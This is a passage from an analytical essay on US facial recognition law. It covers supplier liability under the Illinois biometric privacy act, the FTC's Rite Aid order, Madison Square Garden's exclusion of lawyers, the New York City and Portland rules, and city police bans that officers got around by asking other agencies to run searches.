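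There is little sign that suppliers checked whether customers had kept these promises. Kronos agreed in its settlement to notify its Illinois cloud customers that they had to adopt a deletion schedule, inform workers in writing and get a release covering both companies. As the workers' lawyers described the terms, Kronos did not have to ask for copies of the releases or cut off an employer that had none, yet the lawyers said the terms would "ensure" protection for employees.

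Oberly goes a little further, suggesting that suppliers reserve a right to review and approve the customer's privacy wording, and that they make customers cover the legal costs if something goes wrong. A right to reimbursement gives the customer a reason to be careful, but it is worth little if the customer is a small employer and the claim covers thousands of people.

### What the rules reward

| Where the data goes | Example | Does the supplier need consent? |
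|---|---|---|
| The supplier's servers | Kronos's cloud service | Yes, and so does the employer |
| The employer's own system only | Kronos clocks without the cloud service | Probably not, but the employer does |
| The user's phone only | Samsung Gallery | No |
| The user's phone, with encrypted copies on the supplier's servers | Apple Photos | Possibly, depending on the trial |

A supplier can try to avoid liability by making sure that its customers get consent or by never receiving the biometric data. The second is cheaper and safer, because checking thousands of employers costs money and can fail, while a supplier that never receives a fingerprint has little left to prove. Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026) notes that businesses have explored such designs for years to reduce legal risk. The firm advises them, where feasible,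 to keep biometric data on the user's device and retain no ability to access, change or use it. It still recommends that they consider notices and consent forms as extra protection.

This benefits people because a company cannot leak or sell faceprints that it does not have. Kronos's opponents recalled in their motion that, in the bankruptcy that prompted the Illinois Act, the parent company of the payment business Pay By Touch offered its database of customers' fingerprints to creditors. Data stored across millions of phones is much less useful to a thief or a buyer.

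The drawback is that the test discourages suppliers from policing their customers. The judge in the NBA 2K case treated Amazon's contractual power over customers' content as evidence of control, and Apple's ability to lock or delete files counted against Apple. I infer that a supplier is easier to sue if it reserves the right to inspect a customer's faceprints or delete those collected without consent, and safer if it gives up any such power, even if its customers scan people who never agreed to it.

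A supplier can make its customers get consent without holding any biometric data itself. It could sell a time clock that won't enroll a new worker until she signs a release on its screen, and that stores her fingerprint only on the employer's own system. The Act permits this design but gives a supplier that holds no data little reason to adopt it, apart from customers' wish to avoid being sued themselves.

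## Shops and venues: Rite Aid, Madison Square Garden and Portland

A shop that scans the face of everyone who enters can't get signed consent first, as an employer with a fingerprint clock can. American authorities have taken three approaches to such businesses. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) barred the drugstore chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. New York City allows scanning by businesses that post a sign, while Portland, Oregon, bans it.

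### Rite Aid's watchlist

From October 2012 to July 2020, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to keep out people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The FTC (2023) described the system in a complaint to a federal court in Pennsylvania. Rite Aid settled but disagreed with the allegations, according to WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*, so no court tested them, but much of the evidence is the company's own records.

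Rite Aid's store security staff built the watchlist from store camera stills, phone photos of people, and sometimes photos of a driver's license or a picture on a video screen. They labeled each photograph with the person's name and year of birth, if known, and what the person had supposedly done. The company trained staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible," and the list grew to at least tens of thousands of people, some of them children. Rite Aid generally kept the pictures indefinitely.

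Rite Aid had sensible rules about picture quality, such as even lighting and no glasses, but staff often ignored them. One employee told a supplier that most of the pictures from the face recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because many incidents happened at night, when the cameras worked worst.

When the software matched a shopper to the list, it sent an alert to employees' phones with both pictures and an instruction. For most people on the list, the instruction was "Approach and Identify," which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. Other instructions were to watch the person, escort a patient to the pharmacy counter or call 911. Rite Aid and its suppliers set the minimum similarity score for a match, but the alerts generally left out the score, so employees could not tell a strong match from a weak one.

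Rite Aid staff were supposed to check a match by calling out the name on the list. By July 2020 most entries had no name, but employees still recorded thousands of times when they asked people to leave because of a match to a nameless picture.

### Following and accusing shoppers

The FTC found some of the false matches by looking at where the alerts came from. Between December 2019 and July 2020, Rite Aid's software sent more than 5,000 alerts to stores over 100 miles from the store that had added the picture. During one five-day period, a single picture set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores.

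| Where staff added the picture | Alerts by July 2020 |
|---|---|
| The Bronx, May 2020 | Over 1,000, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles |
| Near Seattle, November 2019 | Hundreds, over half of them in or near New York City |
| Norfolk, Virginia, November 2019 | Hundreds, mostly around Detroit, New York City and Philadelphia |

The Bronx picture accounted for nearly 5% of the chain's alerts in that period, so the software must have sent more than 20,000 alerts in about ten weeks. Employees recorded the outcomes of only a third of the alerts between December and July. They marked thousands of those as false, so the real number of false alerts was probably much higher.

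Rite Aid compared shoppers in Los Angeles with people suspected of stealing in New York. If each store had used a shorter list of people reported nearby, the same software would probably have identified most of the same thieves with far fewer false alarms.

Employees acted on the alerts. According to the complaint, they followed shoppers, searched them, accused them of theft in front of their children or coworkers, and sent them away without their medicine. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl over a false match, and her mother missed work because the girl was so upset. In another store, staff called the police about a Black woman before realizing the picture on the list showed, in their words, "a white lady with blonde hair."

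Human review, a common safeguard against software errors, often made matters worse at Rite Aid. When told only to observe or serve a shopper, employees recorded asking the person to leave more often than they recorded observing. Company policy called for an hour or two of training, but Rite Aid rarely verified that employees had received it, and the training hardly mentioned that a match could be wrong.

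### Which neighborhoods had the cameras

About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in other areas. A store in one of those other areas was therefore about six times as likely to have the system. The company had prioritized what it called "urban" areas and stores along public transportation routes, and the FTC alleged that it never considered how this would affect minority shoppers.

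Reuters had independently found a similar pattern. Its reporters visited all 75 Rite Aid stores in Manhattan and central Los Angeles and found the cameras in 33, including 17 of the 25 stores in poorer areas, according to Gizmodo Australia.

The software also seems to have worked worse in some of these places. Alerts were significantly more likely to have low scores in stores where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in stores in mostly white areas. Low scores are indirect evidence, since the FTC had no measured false match rate for each group and Rite Aid had never tried to measure one. Black shoppers were therefore more likely to be scanned, and probably also more likely to be misidentified when they were.

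The contract with Rite Aid's first supplier disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification, and the second supplier's alerts described each match as only "PROBABLE." The FTC did not sue either supplier. It treated the disclaimers as warnings that Rite Aid should have heeded by testing the software or at least asking for test results.

### The five-year ban and the deletion of models

The settlement bars Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance, in its stores or online, for five years. The FTC used its general power over unfair business practices because there is no federal biometric statute. It accused Rite Aid of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and did not claim that scanning people without consent was illegal in itself. A competitor that tests its software, trains its staff and maintains its watchlist carefully can therefore probably still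 scan everyone who walks in.

According to FTC guidance for businesses, Rite Aid also had to delete the photographs and videos it had collected, along with "any data, models, or algorithms" derived from them. The FTC press release says Rite Aid had to direct third parties to delete theirs too. Lawyers often call the deletion of models algorithmic disgorgement. It is meant to stop developers from profiting from data they should not have used, since a developer that trains a network on people's faces keeps most of the benefit even after deleting the pictures.

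The order went further than the deletions at Facebook and Clearview, where the companies kept the photographs, and the Texas settlement, which did not require Meta to destroy its models.

The clause on models may have had little effect. When a shop adds a face to a watchlist, the software stores a new faceprint but does not change the network that computes faceprints. A model would have needed deleting only if one of Rite Aid's suppliers had trained it on the shoppers' pictures, and the FTC did not allege that. The suppliers were also not parties to the case, so Rite Aid could tell them to delete data or models but had no obvious way to check that they did. Requiring a company to delete models would matter more if it had trained its own system on customers' data.

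The duty to delete photographs was somewhat more important because Rite Aid had filed for bankruptcy in October 2023, two months before the settlement. The order kept the company from offering its watchlist to creditors, as Pay By Touch's parent company had done with fingerprints.

If Rite Aid had resumed biometric surveillance after the ban, it would have had to prove the system's accuracy before using it, post clear notices, answer complaints in writing, and shut the system down if errors put customers at risk. Its chief executive would have had to certify compliance every year.

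Rite Aid never used any of these safeguards. It filed for bankruptcy again in May 2025 and closed its last 89 stores that October (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*). The order did not cause this. Fortune (2023) listed claims over opioid prescriptions among the reasons for the first bankruptcy.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Rite Aid Drops Facial Recognition Tech* reports that Rite Aid switched the cameras off in July 2020, after Reuters asked about them, and told the news agency that other large companies were also rethinking the technology. The FTC's ban came more than three years later, so it did not stop the scanning, but it prevented Rite Aid from returning to the system and gave other retailers a detailed list of what not to do. The terms the agency announced included no payment to the shoppers.

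### Lawyers barred from Madison Square Garden

Madison Square Garden Entertainment owns Madison Square Garden and Radio City Music Hall in New York. According to *Madison Square Garden Made Dossier on Activists Who Opposed Facial Recognition* (Cox, 2026), it has used face recognition at the Garden since 2018. In late 2022 Kelly Conlon, a New Jersey lawyer, took her daughter to a Radio City show on a Girl Scouts trip. ABA Journal's *Girl Scouts mom is ousted from Rockettes show* reported that a guard stopped her in the lobby because the software had recognized her as an employee of a firm that was suing a restaurant with the same owner as Radio City.

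The company excludes everyone at such firms, including lawyers who have nothing to do with the case. James Dolan, who controls the company, defended the policy on television. According to Fortune (2023), he said that if someone is suing you, "you don't have to welcome the person into your home," and confirmed that the company used face recognition to enforce the policy.

One court filing put the number of excluded lawyers at more than 1,500, but a lawyer for the arena told WIRED it was probably closer to 900, Facilities Dive reports. The arena's owner has since sued WIRED over an article about its surveillance, according to Paste's *MSG is suing Wired over recent surveillance article*.

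The software identified Conlon correctly, so testing, training and better pictures, the main remedies in the Rite Aid order, would only have made it more effective at keeping her out. A venue could always have refused to admit its opponents' lawyers, but the ban would have been mostly unenforceable without facial recognition, because no guard could memorize 900 faces and pick them out of a crowd arriving for a basketball game.

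The lawyers had some success with rules unrelated to biometrics. Fortune (2023) reported that in November 2022 a judge ruled that Larry Hutcher and his colleagues could attend concerts and plays at the company's venues with valid tickets, but the ruling did not cover Knicks games. *Madison Square Garden's use of facial recognition technology to bar certain lawyers* (Georgetown Free Speech Project, 2023) notes that a state judge found the exclusion policy contrary to New York civil rights law. Such suits challenge the exclusion but do not help the thousands of other people the cameras scan on the same evening.

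### What New York City's law allows

Under a New York City law in force since 2021, a shop, restaurant or venue that collects customers' biometric data must post a notice, and it may not sell, lease or trade the data or "otherwise profit from the transaction" of it. National Law Review's *2025 Year-In-Review* (2025) gives the damages as $500 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, and says a business has 30 days to fix a violation. A shop that failed to post a notice can presumably avoid damages by posting one within that time.

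Customers can sue under this law, as they can in Illinois, but on far fewer grounds, because the city doesn't require consent or limit whom a business may put on a watchlist or why.

Aaron Gross and Jacob Blumenkrantz therefore relied on the word "profit" when they brought a class action against Madison Square Garden in 2023. They argued that the company shared visitors' data with an outside supplier that helped it identify and exclude lawyers, and that it profited because the exclusions discouraged lawsuits and so saved it legal costs. A magistrate judge accepted the theory, but Judge Lewis Kaplan rejected it and dismissed the suit in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *Madison Square Garden Defeats Suit Over Facial Recognition*.

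Judge Kaplan allowed that the practice might be objectionable, according to Biometric Update's *MSGE wins dismissal of biometric data privacy law allegations*. But JD Supra's *Plaintiffs' attorneys continue to test class action theories* explains that a company breaks the city's law only if it profits from the exchange of the data itself. Madison Square Garden had paid its supplier for a security service and was not paid for the face data.

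This reading of the law seems right, since its drafters were evidently worried about a market in biometric data. But it also lets a business do almost anything with customers' face data as long as it shares the data only with its contractors. Chris Dowling brought the same claims against the operator of Citi Field, the New York Mets' stadium, and the operator answered that it had not sold anyone's data, according to Constangy's *Fan challenges use of facial recognition at New York Mets' Citi Field*. A suit over palm scanners at Amazon and Starbucks also mostly failed, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric data privacy lawsuit against Amazon, Starbucks mostly thrown out*.

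In December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed another claim, *Schottenstein*, in which the plaintiff had cited rulings under the Illinois Act. The court called the two laws "meaningfully different" because New York City's forbids profiting from a transaction in biometric information, but not from the information itself. In National Law Review, lawyers who defend companies in such cases wrote that they hope this will keep the city from becoming the next Illinois for biometric lawsuits.

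Under the Illinois Act, someone like Conlon could sue without showing that anyone had made money from her face.

### The proposals of 2026

New York City Council member Shahana Hanif first introduced a bill against face scanning by businesses after the news about the lawyers, according to Documented's *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition* (2026). She introduced the current version in January 2026. It would bar places open to the public, such as stores, arenas and concert halls, from identifying or verifying customers by their faces, voices, fingerprints or gait. Customers could sue for up to $5,000 for each intentional or reckless violation.

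The bill summary in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 213* (2026) also mentions written consent, so it is not entirely clear whether a business could still scan customers who gave it. If it could, an arena might put consent in the ticket terms, and a fan who wanted to see the game would have little choice, much like an Illinois worker whose employer uses a fingerprint clock.

Hackers unexpectedly helped the campaign in June 2026, when the group ShinyHunters published 45 gigabytes of Madison Square Garden's data after the company missed a ransom deadline (Constantin, 2026, *ShinyHunters published 45GB of Madison Square Garden data*). The files included surveillance records of up to 26 million visitors. In 2023 the company had said that the system kept images only of people it had banned or considered a security risk. The statement may have been accurate, since the records weren't necessarily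 images, but few visitors would have guessed from it how much the company was recording.

The files also contained a document titled "Facial Recognition Activists," with background information on three critics of the system and their past comments. One was Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future. Cox reports that someone at the company took a screenshot of her tweet asking which council members might introduce a ban, 16 hours after she posted it.

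By August, a majority of the council (28 of 51 members) had sponsored Hanif's bill, according to Lane (2026), in *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'*. Samuel Levine, the city's commissioner of consumer and worker protection, supported it on behalf of the mayor's administration. Levine led consumer protection at the FTC when it settled with Rite Aid. In that case he obtained a temporary ban on the company's use of facial recognition, with detailed safeguards to follow, and he now wants the city to forbid the practice.

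The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had not endorsed the bill. On November 13, 2026, after the council banned the use of personal data to set individual prices, the campaign group S.T.O.P. renewed its call for the face recognition ban, so the bill had evidently not passed by then.

Madison Square Garden answers that people have always recognized one another's faces and that it merely does so electronically. This ignores the difference in scale that makes the system useful to the company. Retailers have a better argument. The grocery chain Wegmans uses face recognition in some stores to prevent theft, and a shop has a legitimate interest in spotting a man who attacked a cashier last week. A ban would stop these uses as well as Madison Square Garden's blacklist of lawyers. A narrower rule could limit watchlists to people with a record of violence or theft in that shop, but somebody would have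 to inspect the lists.

### Portland's ban

Portland had already gone as far as Hanif proposes. Its city council voted unanimously on September 9, 2020, to ban private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public, and the law took effect on January 1, 2021. Portland was the first American city to do this, according to Hunton. The council cited racial and gender bias in the technology and the excessive surveillance of marginalized communities.

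The ordinance has three exceptions. A business may use face recognition where another law requires it, people may unlock their own or their employers' devices with it, and social media apps may detect faces automatically. There is no exception for preventing theft. According to JD Supra's *Portland's New Facial Recognition Ban Increases Litigation Risk, Creates Uncertainty*, it is now illegal for a shop to compare people at the entrance with pictures of suspected shoplifters. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Portland Becomes First Jurisdiction to Ban Certain Uses of Facial Recognition* (2021) warned that the ordinance does not define "distinctly private" places, which fall outside the ban.

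| | May a shop scan everyone who enters? | Damages |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Only with each person's written consent | $1,000 or $5,000, usually once per person |
| New York City, current law | Yes, if it posts a notice | $500 or $5,000 per violation |
| New York City, Hanif's bill | No | Up to $5,000 per violation |
| Portland | No | $1,000 for each day of violation |

In Portland, a person who can prove a loss larger than the fixed damages may claim that loss instead, plus lawyers' fees. Holland & Knight (2020) expected the ordinance to set off a "firestorm" of class actions like the one in Illinois.

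Almost two years after the ban took effect, Brian Norby and Jacqueline May brought what seems to have been the first suit under it, *Norby v Jackson Food Stores*. They sued Jacksons, a convenience store chain, on behalf of everyone its system had scanned in the city, and said it had kept using the software despite the ban. According to InfoLawGroup's *Portland's Facial-Recognition Ban Sees its First Lawsuit; Baltimore's Ban Expires*, the chain had 33 stores in Portland and, by the plaintiffs' account, used face recognition in three.

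Stoel Rives' *Class Action Suits Targeting Biometric Information Continue to Seek Large Payouts* reports that the plaintiffs each visited the same store on January 5, 2021, and alleged no specific harm beyond the scan. They put the class's claim at more than $10 million. At $1,000 per person per day, 10,000 visits would come to $10 million, and three busy convenience stores could have that many customers within a couple of weeks.

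The ordinance could produce even larger sums, because it awards $1,000 "for each day of violation." If a store runs an illegal camera for 100 days and a customer comes in once, she might claim $1,000 for her visit or $100,000 for the whole period. White Castle faced a similar question in Illinois until the legislature intervened. The Jacksons suit is not much help in answering this question, because its outcome is unclear.

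### Compliance with the ban

There is little direct evidence of how many Portland businesses obey the ban. The predicted wave of lawsuits did not come. Perhaps most shops gave the technology up or never had it, but an illegal system is also easy to miss, because software can run face recognition on footage from ordinary security cameras. Rite Aid had used the technology in and around Portland, but it switched its system off two months before the council voted, so its decision is not evidence of how well the ban works.

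Portland's ban covers places open to the public, but its clearest effect is on a product for homes, because Ring withholds its Familiar Faces feature in the city. Large companies that sell one product everywhere seem to take the ordinance seriously, but Jacksons allegedly did not, at least in three stores.

Still, a Portland store that obeys the ban doesn't scan a shopper's face at all, while a New York City store that obeys the law posts a sign telling her about the scanning. She can then go elsewhere, which is easy enough when she wants groceries but much harder when she has paid for concert tickets or needs a prescription.

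### How anyone found out

The city's sign rule is weak, but the signs reveal who is scanning, which gave campaigners the facts they needed to demand a stronger rule. Wegmans posted its notices because of the city's law, and Central Current, a news site in upstate New York, traces the scramble for new rules across the state to those signs. Onondaga County's legislature has since passed its own disclosure law.

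But a sign rule depends on the honesty of the business, because customers can't easily tell when a shop breaks it by keeping quiet. According to the FTC, Rite Aid told employees not to reveal its system to customers or the media, though the company told Reuters that signs in its stores had alerted customers. Portland's ban has the same weakness, since a store that breaks it is unlikely to say so.

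No official inspection uncovered the scanning in any of these cases. Reporters found Rite Aid's cameras by going from store to store. Madison Square Garden revealed its own scanning by turning people away at the door, and hackers revealed the rest. Norby and May probably knew about the Jacksons system beforehand, since both went to the same store on the fifth day of the ban. Customers would have much less reason to suspect a business that identified them quietly, say to study how often they came and what they bought.

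The Rite Aid order dealt with this problem more directly. If the chain had used such a system again after the ban, it would have had to give written notice to each person it added to the watchlist and each person it acted against because of a match. A shopper wrongly asked to leave would then have learned that software was the reason, and a person on the list could have disputed the entry. But most people on Rite Aid's old list had no recorded name, so staff would have had to hand such people the notice in person or leave them off the list.

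## San Francisco and Austin, where cities banned police use

In 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police from using face recognition, and Austin did the same in 2020. Portland's council banned it for shops as well as for the city's police. A police ban should be easier to enforce than a rule for shops, because a city government controls the police budget and can demand records. But a detective can ask a colleague in the next town to run the search, which a shop manager usually can't do.

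### San Francisco's ordinance

San Francisco's facial recognition ban grew out of a mistake by an automated license plate reader, which took Denise Green's Lexus for a stolen car. Six police officers forced her to her knees at gunpoint. The city spent $500,000 to settle her lawsuits and then reviewed its surveillance tools more broadly, according to *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (Mehrotra, 2019). The Board of Supervisors, the city's council, approved the ban in May 2019. The one supervisor who voted no, a former prosecutor, worried about "politicizing these decisions," the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported.

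The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 107-19* (2019) forbids the police and almost every other city office to "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition technology or any information obtained from it. The district attorney and the sheriff can exempt their investigations by certifying in writing that they need a particular tool. Federally regulated facilities at the airport and the port are also exempt.

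The ordinance doesn't bind companies or individuals. A San Francisco store can scan its customers' faces, and Mehrotra notes that the store can share its camera footage with the police. A department that receives a face recognition result it did not ask for does not break the ban as long as it logs the result in its annual surveillance report.

San Francisco employees soon discovered that the ban covered any city-issued iPhone that could unlock by recognizing its owner's face, even with the feature turned off, according to Techdirt's *San Francisco Amends Facial Recognition Ban*. The Board of Supervisors fixed this in December 2019 with *Ordinance No. 286-19*, which lets a department own a device with built-in face recognition if it needs the device for other reasons, can't delete the feature and doesn't use it.

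The amendment also changed the ban, which now covers face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device." Read literally, this wording might not cover a search that another police force runs on its own computer. The police department has not relied on this reading, and it fits badly with the exception for unsolicited results. That exception would hardly be necessary if the ban did not cover outside searches.

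The ban did end one system. Around the time it passed, police staff asked a supplier, DataWorks Plus, to disable face recognition software that searched mug shots. Neither the public nor the office of the ordinance's sponsor, Aaron Peskin, had known about the software, and the city had said it stopped testing face recognition in 2017.

### Searches by other police forces

For a Washington Post investigation, MacMillan (2024) reviewed police documents from San Francisco and Austin and found that officers in both cities had gotten around the bans by having other agencies run facial recognition searches for them.

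In San Francisco, two officers made all five known requests, in 2020 and 2021, to try to identify suspects in robberies, stabbings and an aggravated assault. None of the requests produced a match. Most went to a fusion center, an office where local, state and federal agencies pool intelligence, and one to the police in neighboring Daly City.

The department had disclosed the five searches itself, in a report the ordinance requires. A spokesman told MacMillan that the requests violated the ordinance and that the department had not authorized them. Internal investigators examined all five, but the spokesman would not say whether the department had disciplined anyone, and the city imposed no consequences on the department.

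Austin's council adopted its ban in June 2020, after the murder of George Floyd, in a resolution that also restricted tear gas and chokeholds. The ban forbids city employees to use face recognition or "information obtained" from it, unless the city manager approves an exception for an imminent threat.

Austin officers got around the ban through police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away, who had an account with Clearview AI. Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers emailed Leander at least six times to ask for a face search. In at least seven other cases, Leander sent results without a clear request. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin detectives shared his name with one another. One detective wrote to him, "I was referred to you by our Robbery Unit."

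Some of these searches produced hits. An Austin officer replied "That's him!" to one set of pictures, and prosecutors later charged the man with aggravated assault. Another search pointed to a 20-year-old man as a suspect in an armed robbery. He said he was innocent, while prosecutors cited a matching hand tattoo and clothing. Both men were awaiting trial when MacMillan's article appeared.

Austin's police department said nobody had authorized the searches and that it had begun investigating. The city said it had not known about them, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. Neither city is known to have punished an officer.

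Clearview forbids police customers to share their accounts with other agencies, but its software made results easy to export. In 2023 its chief executive told customers that the company would restrict exports, partly because people untrained in face recognition were more likely to make mistakes with the results. The Leander officer could still paste the pictures into an email, and he appears to have done so after this warning. Clearview's terms were no more effective here than the city's rule.

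A department may also receive face search results without asking for them. In a case made public in September 2020, San Francisco police circulated a bulletin picturing a man they suspected of firing a gun. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, which serves agencies across the region, ran the picture through its software and sent back a name. Its director told The Markup, for the article *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans*, that the center runs a face search whenever it gets an identification request and that the city's ban does not apply to the center.

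San Francisco police said officers had already recognized the man themselves. The city's former district attorney, Chesa Boudin, told MacMillan that the department commonly used such bulletins to get face searches while keeping deniability. The department called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory." Boudin's claim is hard to prove or disprove, because a detective who knows the center runs face searches on bulletins doesn't need to mention face recognition.

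### Northampton's loophole and Minneapolis's tighter wording

The Markup examined 17 local bans and found that officials in six of the cities said police could still get facial recognition results from someone else. Pittsburgh's law expressly exempts databases run by other government bodies. Councilman Ricky Burgess voted for it under protest because state agencies would still run searches for the city's police.

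Northampton, Massachusetts, has a law without such an exception. The police chief, Jody Kasper, said that her department could use face recognition results from outside agencies and businesses. Chad Marlow of the ACLU replied that the law forbids the city to spend any resources on face recognition, including officers' time, and that "there are no carve-outs." Marlow's reading seems better, since an officer who reads and follows up a match is spending time on it. But the chief directs her officers' work, so her reading has more practical effect unless a court or the council overrules it.

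The Minneapolis City Council tried to leave less room for interpretation. Its *Ordinance No. 2021-006* (2021) makes it unlawful for city staff to knowingly "request, acquire, or use" information from face recognition. Staff who receive such information by accident must stop using it once they notice and delete it as far as the law permits. An officer who intentionally breaks the rule is subject to discipline, and the city clerk must report violations to the council every year.

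| City | Asking another agency for a search | Using a result that arrives unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Allowed, if a government body runs the database | Allowed, on the same condition |
| Northampton | Allowed according to the police chief, forbidden according to the ACLU | Same dispute |
| San Francisco | Forbidden, as the police department reads the law | Allowed, if the department logs it |
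| Austin | Forbidden in effect, because officers may not use the result | Forbidden, except in an approved emergency |
| Minneapolis | Forbidden | Forbidden, and staff must delete it |

Before the city's ban, Minneapolis police used the county sheriff's facial recognition system, and the sheriff kept a log of its use. In 2018 a police spokesperson said the department had no plans to use the technology. County records later showed that its staff had used the sheriff's system 237 times in five years, according to the Star Tribune's *Minneapolis passes restrictive ban on facial recognition use by police, others* (2021). The department was the sheriff's biggest client. The police chief objected that the council had written the ban without consulting him.

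Unicorn Riot's *Criminal Intel Files Show Facial Recognition, Warrantless Surveillance in Minnesota* reports on the sheriff's log from January 2019 to October 2022. Minneapolis police requested one search four days after the council's vote and a second, for a homicide investigation, eleven days after the vote. According to the outlet, the ban became law six days after the vote, so of the two, only the homicide search was illegal. The log also shows a joint search with another agency in September 2022, but little is known about it.

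If the department had kept averaging about 47 searches a year, it would have made about 79 in the 20 months between the ban and the end of the log. Unicorn Riot identifies two. Some searches may be logged under other names. The log lists 24 for an unnamed "Other Agency," at least seven for the University of Minnesota's police, who work with the city's, and 16 for the city attorney's office. Even if all of these were Minneapolis police searches made after the ban, the total would be about 49. Officers could also have gone through suburban departments, whose requests are in the log too, so this is a rough check and not an upper limit.

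The drop in Minneapolis was probably large, but the tight wording may not have caused it. Austin's rule also covered "information obtained" from the technology, yet its officers still received at least 13 results. San Francisco police told The Markup in early 2021 that they could no longer use any identification from face recognition software, a stricter limit than their ordinance requires. Even so, an officer asked Daly City for a search some time that year. The wording did determine whether a search counted as a violation. San Francisco and Austin had to admit that their officers had no permission, while Pittsburgh police could get a search from a state agency without breaking any rule.

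### Failure, or a handful of searches

One conclusion that MacMillan's findings support is that the bans failed, which fits Burgess's description of Pittsburgh's bill as "window dressing." Officers who knew about the rule asked neighboring police departments to run searches they could not run themselves, and apparently faced no consequences. The known searches are also a minimum, because investigators seldom mention face recognition in their reports, and in most places prosecutors need not tell a defendant that software first identified him. MacMillan found the Austin searches through public records requests and confidential sources, and only for one of the many police departments around the city.

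The other conclusion is that the bans turned a routine tool into an occasional favor.

| City | Known searches before the ban | Known searches after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis | 237 in five years | Two in about 20 months |
| San Francisco | No public count, and the city said testing ended in 2017 | Five, all in 2020 and 2021, with no matches |
| Austin | No public count | At least 13 in about 20 months, with some hits |

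The Minneapolis numbers are the only real comparison, and they support this second view. Austin's 13 searches are also far fewer than the roughly 79 that Minneapolis, a city less than half its size, would have made over the same length of time without a ban. But nobody has published how often Austin police used face recognition before 2020, so it is impossible to say whether the ban reduced its use. In San Francisco, the ban probably did more to stop the police department from building up its own system than to end existing use.

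I think the bans greatly reduced the number of people police searched for, at least in Minneapolis, but did little for the people they still searched for. Someone in Austin whose picture went to Leander had no more protection than someone in a city without a ban, and perhaps less. A department that runs its own searches can train its analysts and audit their logins, but a detective who gets a few photographs by email from a friendly officer elsewhere can do neither. The missing controls matter because face searches had contributed to at least seven wrongful arrests by 2024, according to MacMillan, the first known one in Detroit.

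Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in 2019 that San Francisco should regulate police use instead of prohibiting it. The outsourced searches somewhat support his argument, since a department that may use a system openly has less reason to hide it. But the safeguards he wanted would also need enforcement, and neither city showed much interest in enforcing its ban, which is a far simpler rule.

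The bans rely on discipline because they offer almost nothing to people who sue. In San Francisco and Minneapolis, a person must give the city written notice and 30 days to correct the violation before suing. A department could presumably correct a finished search by deleting the result and posting a notice. If it does nothing, the plaintiff can ask a court to order compliance, but neither ordinance provides damages, so lawyers won't build a business on these cases as they did on lawsuits over fingerprint clocks in Illinois. Minneapolis also bars illegally obtained results as evidence, but only in the city's own proceedings, not in state criminal trials.

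San Francisco has kept its ban but relaxed its other surveillance rules. Proposition E, which voters approved in March 2024, changed the city's administrative code. Police may now use most other new surveillance tools for up to a year before they submit a policy to the Board of Supervisors. After its first report on a tool, a department now has to report only every two years. The reports must list the date and place of each violation of a surveillance policy, but no longer have to describe what the department did about it.

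A better check would be the logs of the agencies that run the searches. The evidence about Minneapolis came from the sheriff, not the city. A city council has no power over a neighboring agency's records, but it could forbid its police to share pictures of suspects with any agency that won't disclose the searches it runs with those pictures.

### Federal agents on city streets

A city's ban doesn't apply to federal agents. Minneapolis defines "City" as its own departments, officers and employees, and its ordinance disclaims any conflict with federal law. A Minneapolis officer may not ask a federal agent for a face search, but federal agents can still scan people's faces in the city.

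Immigration agents use Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a person's face or fingerprints with federal databases. Illinois and Chicago sued the Department of Homeland Security on January 12, 2026, partly over the app. They allege that agents had used it more than 100,000 times nationwide since about June 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*. Agents don't let people decline, and the department keeps every face and fingerprint for 15 years, including those of US citizens.

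The complaint describes a Chicago man who told agents he was a citizen but had no identification with him. They handcuffed him, put him in an unmarked vehicle and scanned his face before releasing him. In Aurora, Illinois, agents stopped two teenagers near a high school, and one agent asked another, "Can you do facial?" Video of that stop alarmed state lawmakers (Rivera, Markoff and colleagues, 2026, *Video shows immigration agents using facial recognition on minors*). The Illinois biometric privacy act does not help the teenagers, because it covers only private entities.

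A city that tried to regulate federal agents directly would probably lose in court. Philadelphia passed a law requiring federal agents to show their badges and take off their masks. In 2026 a federal judge paused it because it likely violated the Constitution by interfering with federal operations, according to Law360's *Feds Win Bid To Pause Philly's ICE Agent Unmasking, ID Law*. A city ban on Mobile Fortify would interfere more, since it would take away a tool the agents use to decide whom to arrest.

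Cities are on firmer legal ground when they refuse to help federal agents. The Trump administration sued Illinois and Chicago over "sanctuary" policies, which stop local officials from cooperating with immigration enforcement. A federal judge dismissed the suit in July 2025 because the Constitution reserves such choices to the states, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chicago Wins Dismissal of Trump Suit Over Sanctuary City Policy* (2025). Law360's *NYC Sanctuary Policies Survive Trump Admin. Lawsuit* reports that another judge dismissed a similar suit against New York City in October 2026. Neither case was about face recognition, but the same principle should let a city refuse to give federal agents its camera footage and booking photographs to search, unless a court orders it to.

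Illinois and Chicago argue in their suit that federal law itself doesn't allow the scanning, because Congress authorized the collection of biometrics inside the country only after the government starts proceedings to remove someone. Agents using Mobile Fortify scan people first and find out afterwards whether they have any reason to hold them. The suit also challenges the whole deployment of Border Patrol agents to Illinois, so a judge could decide it without ruling on the app.

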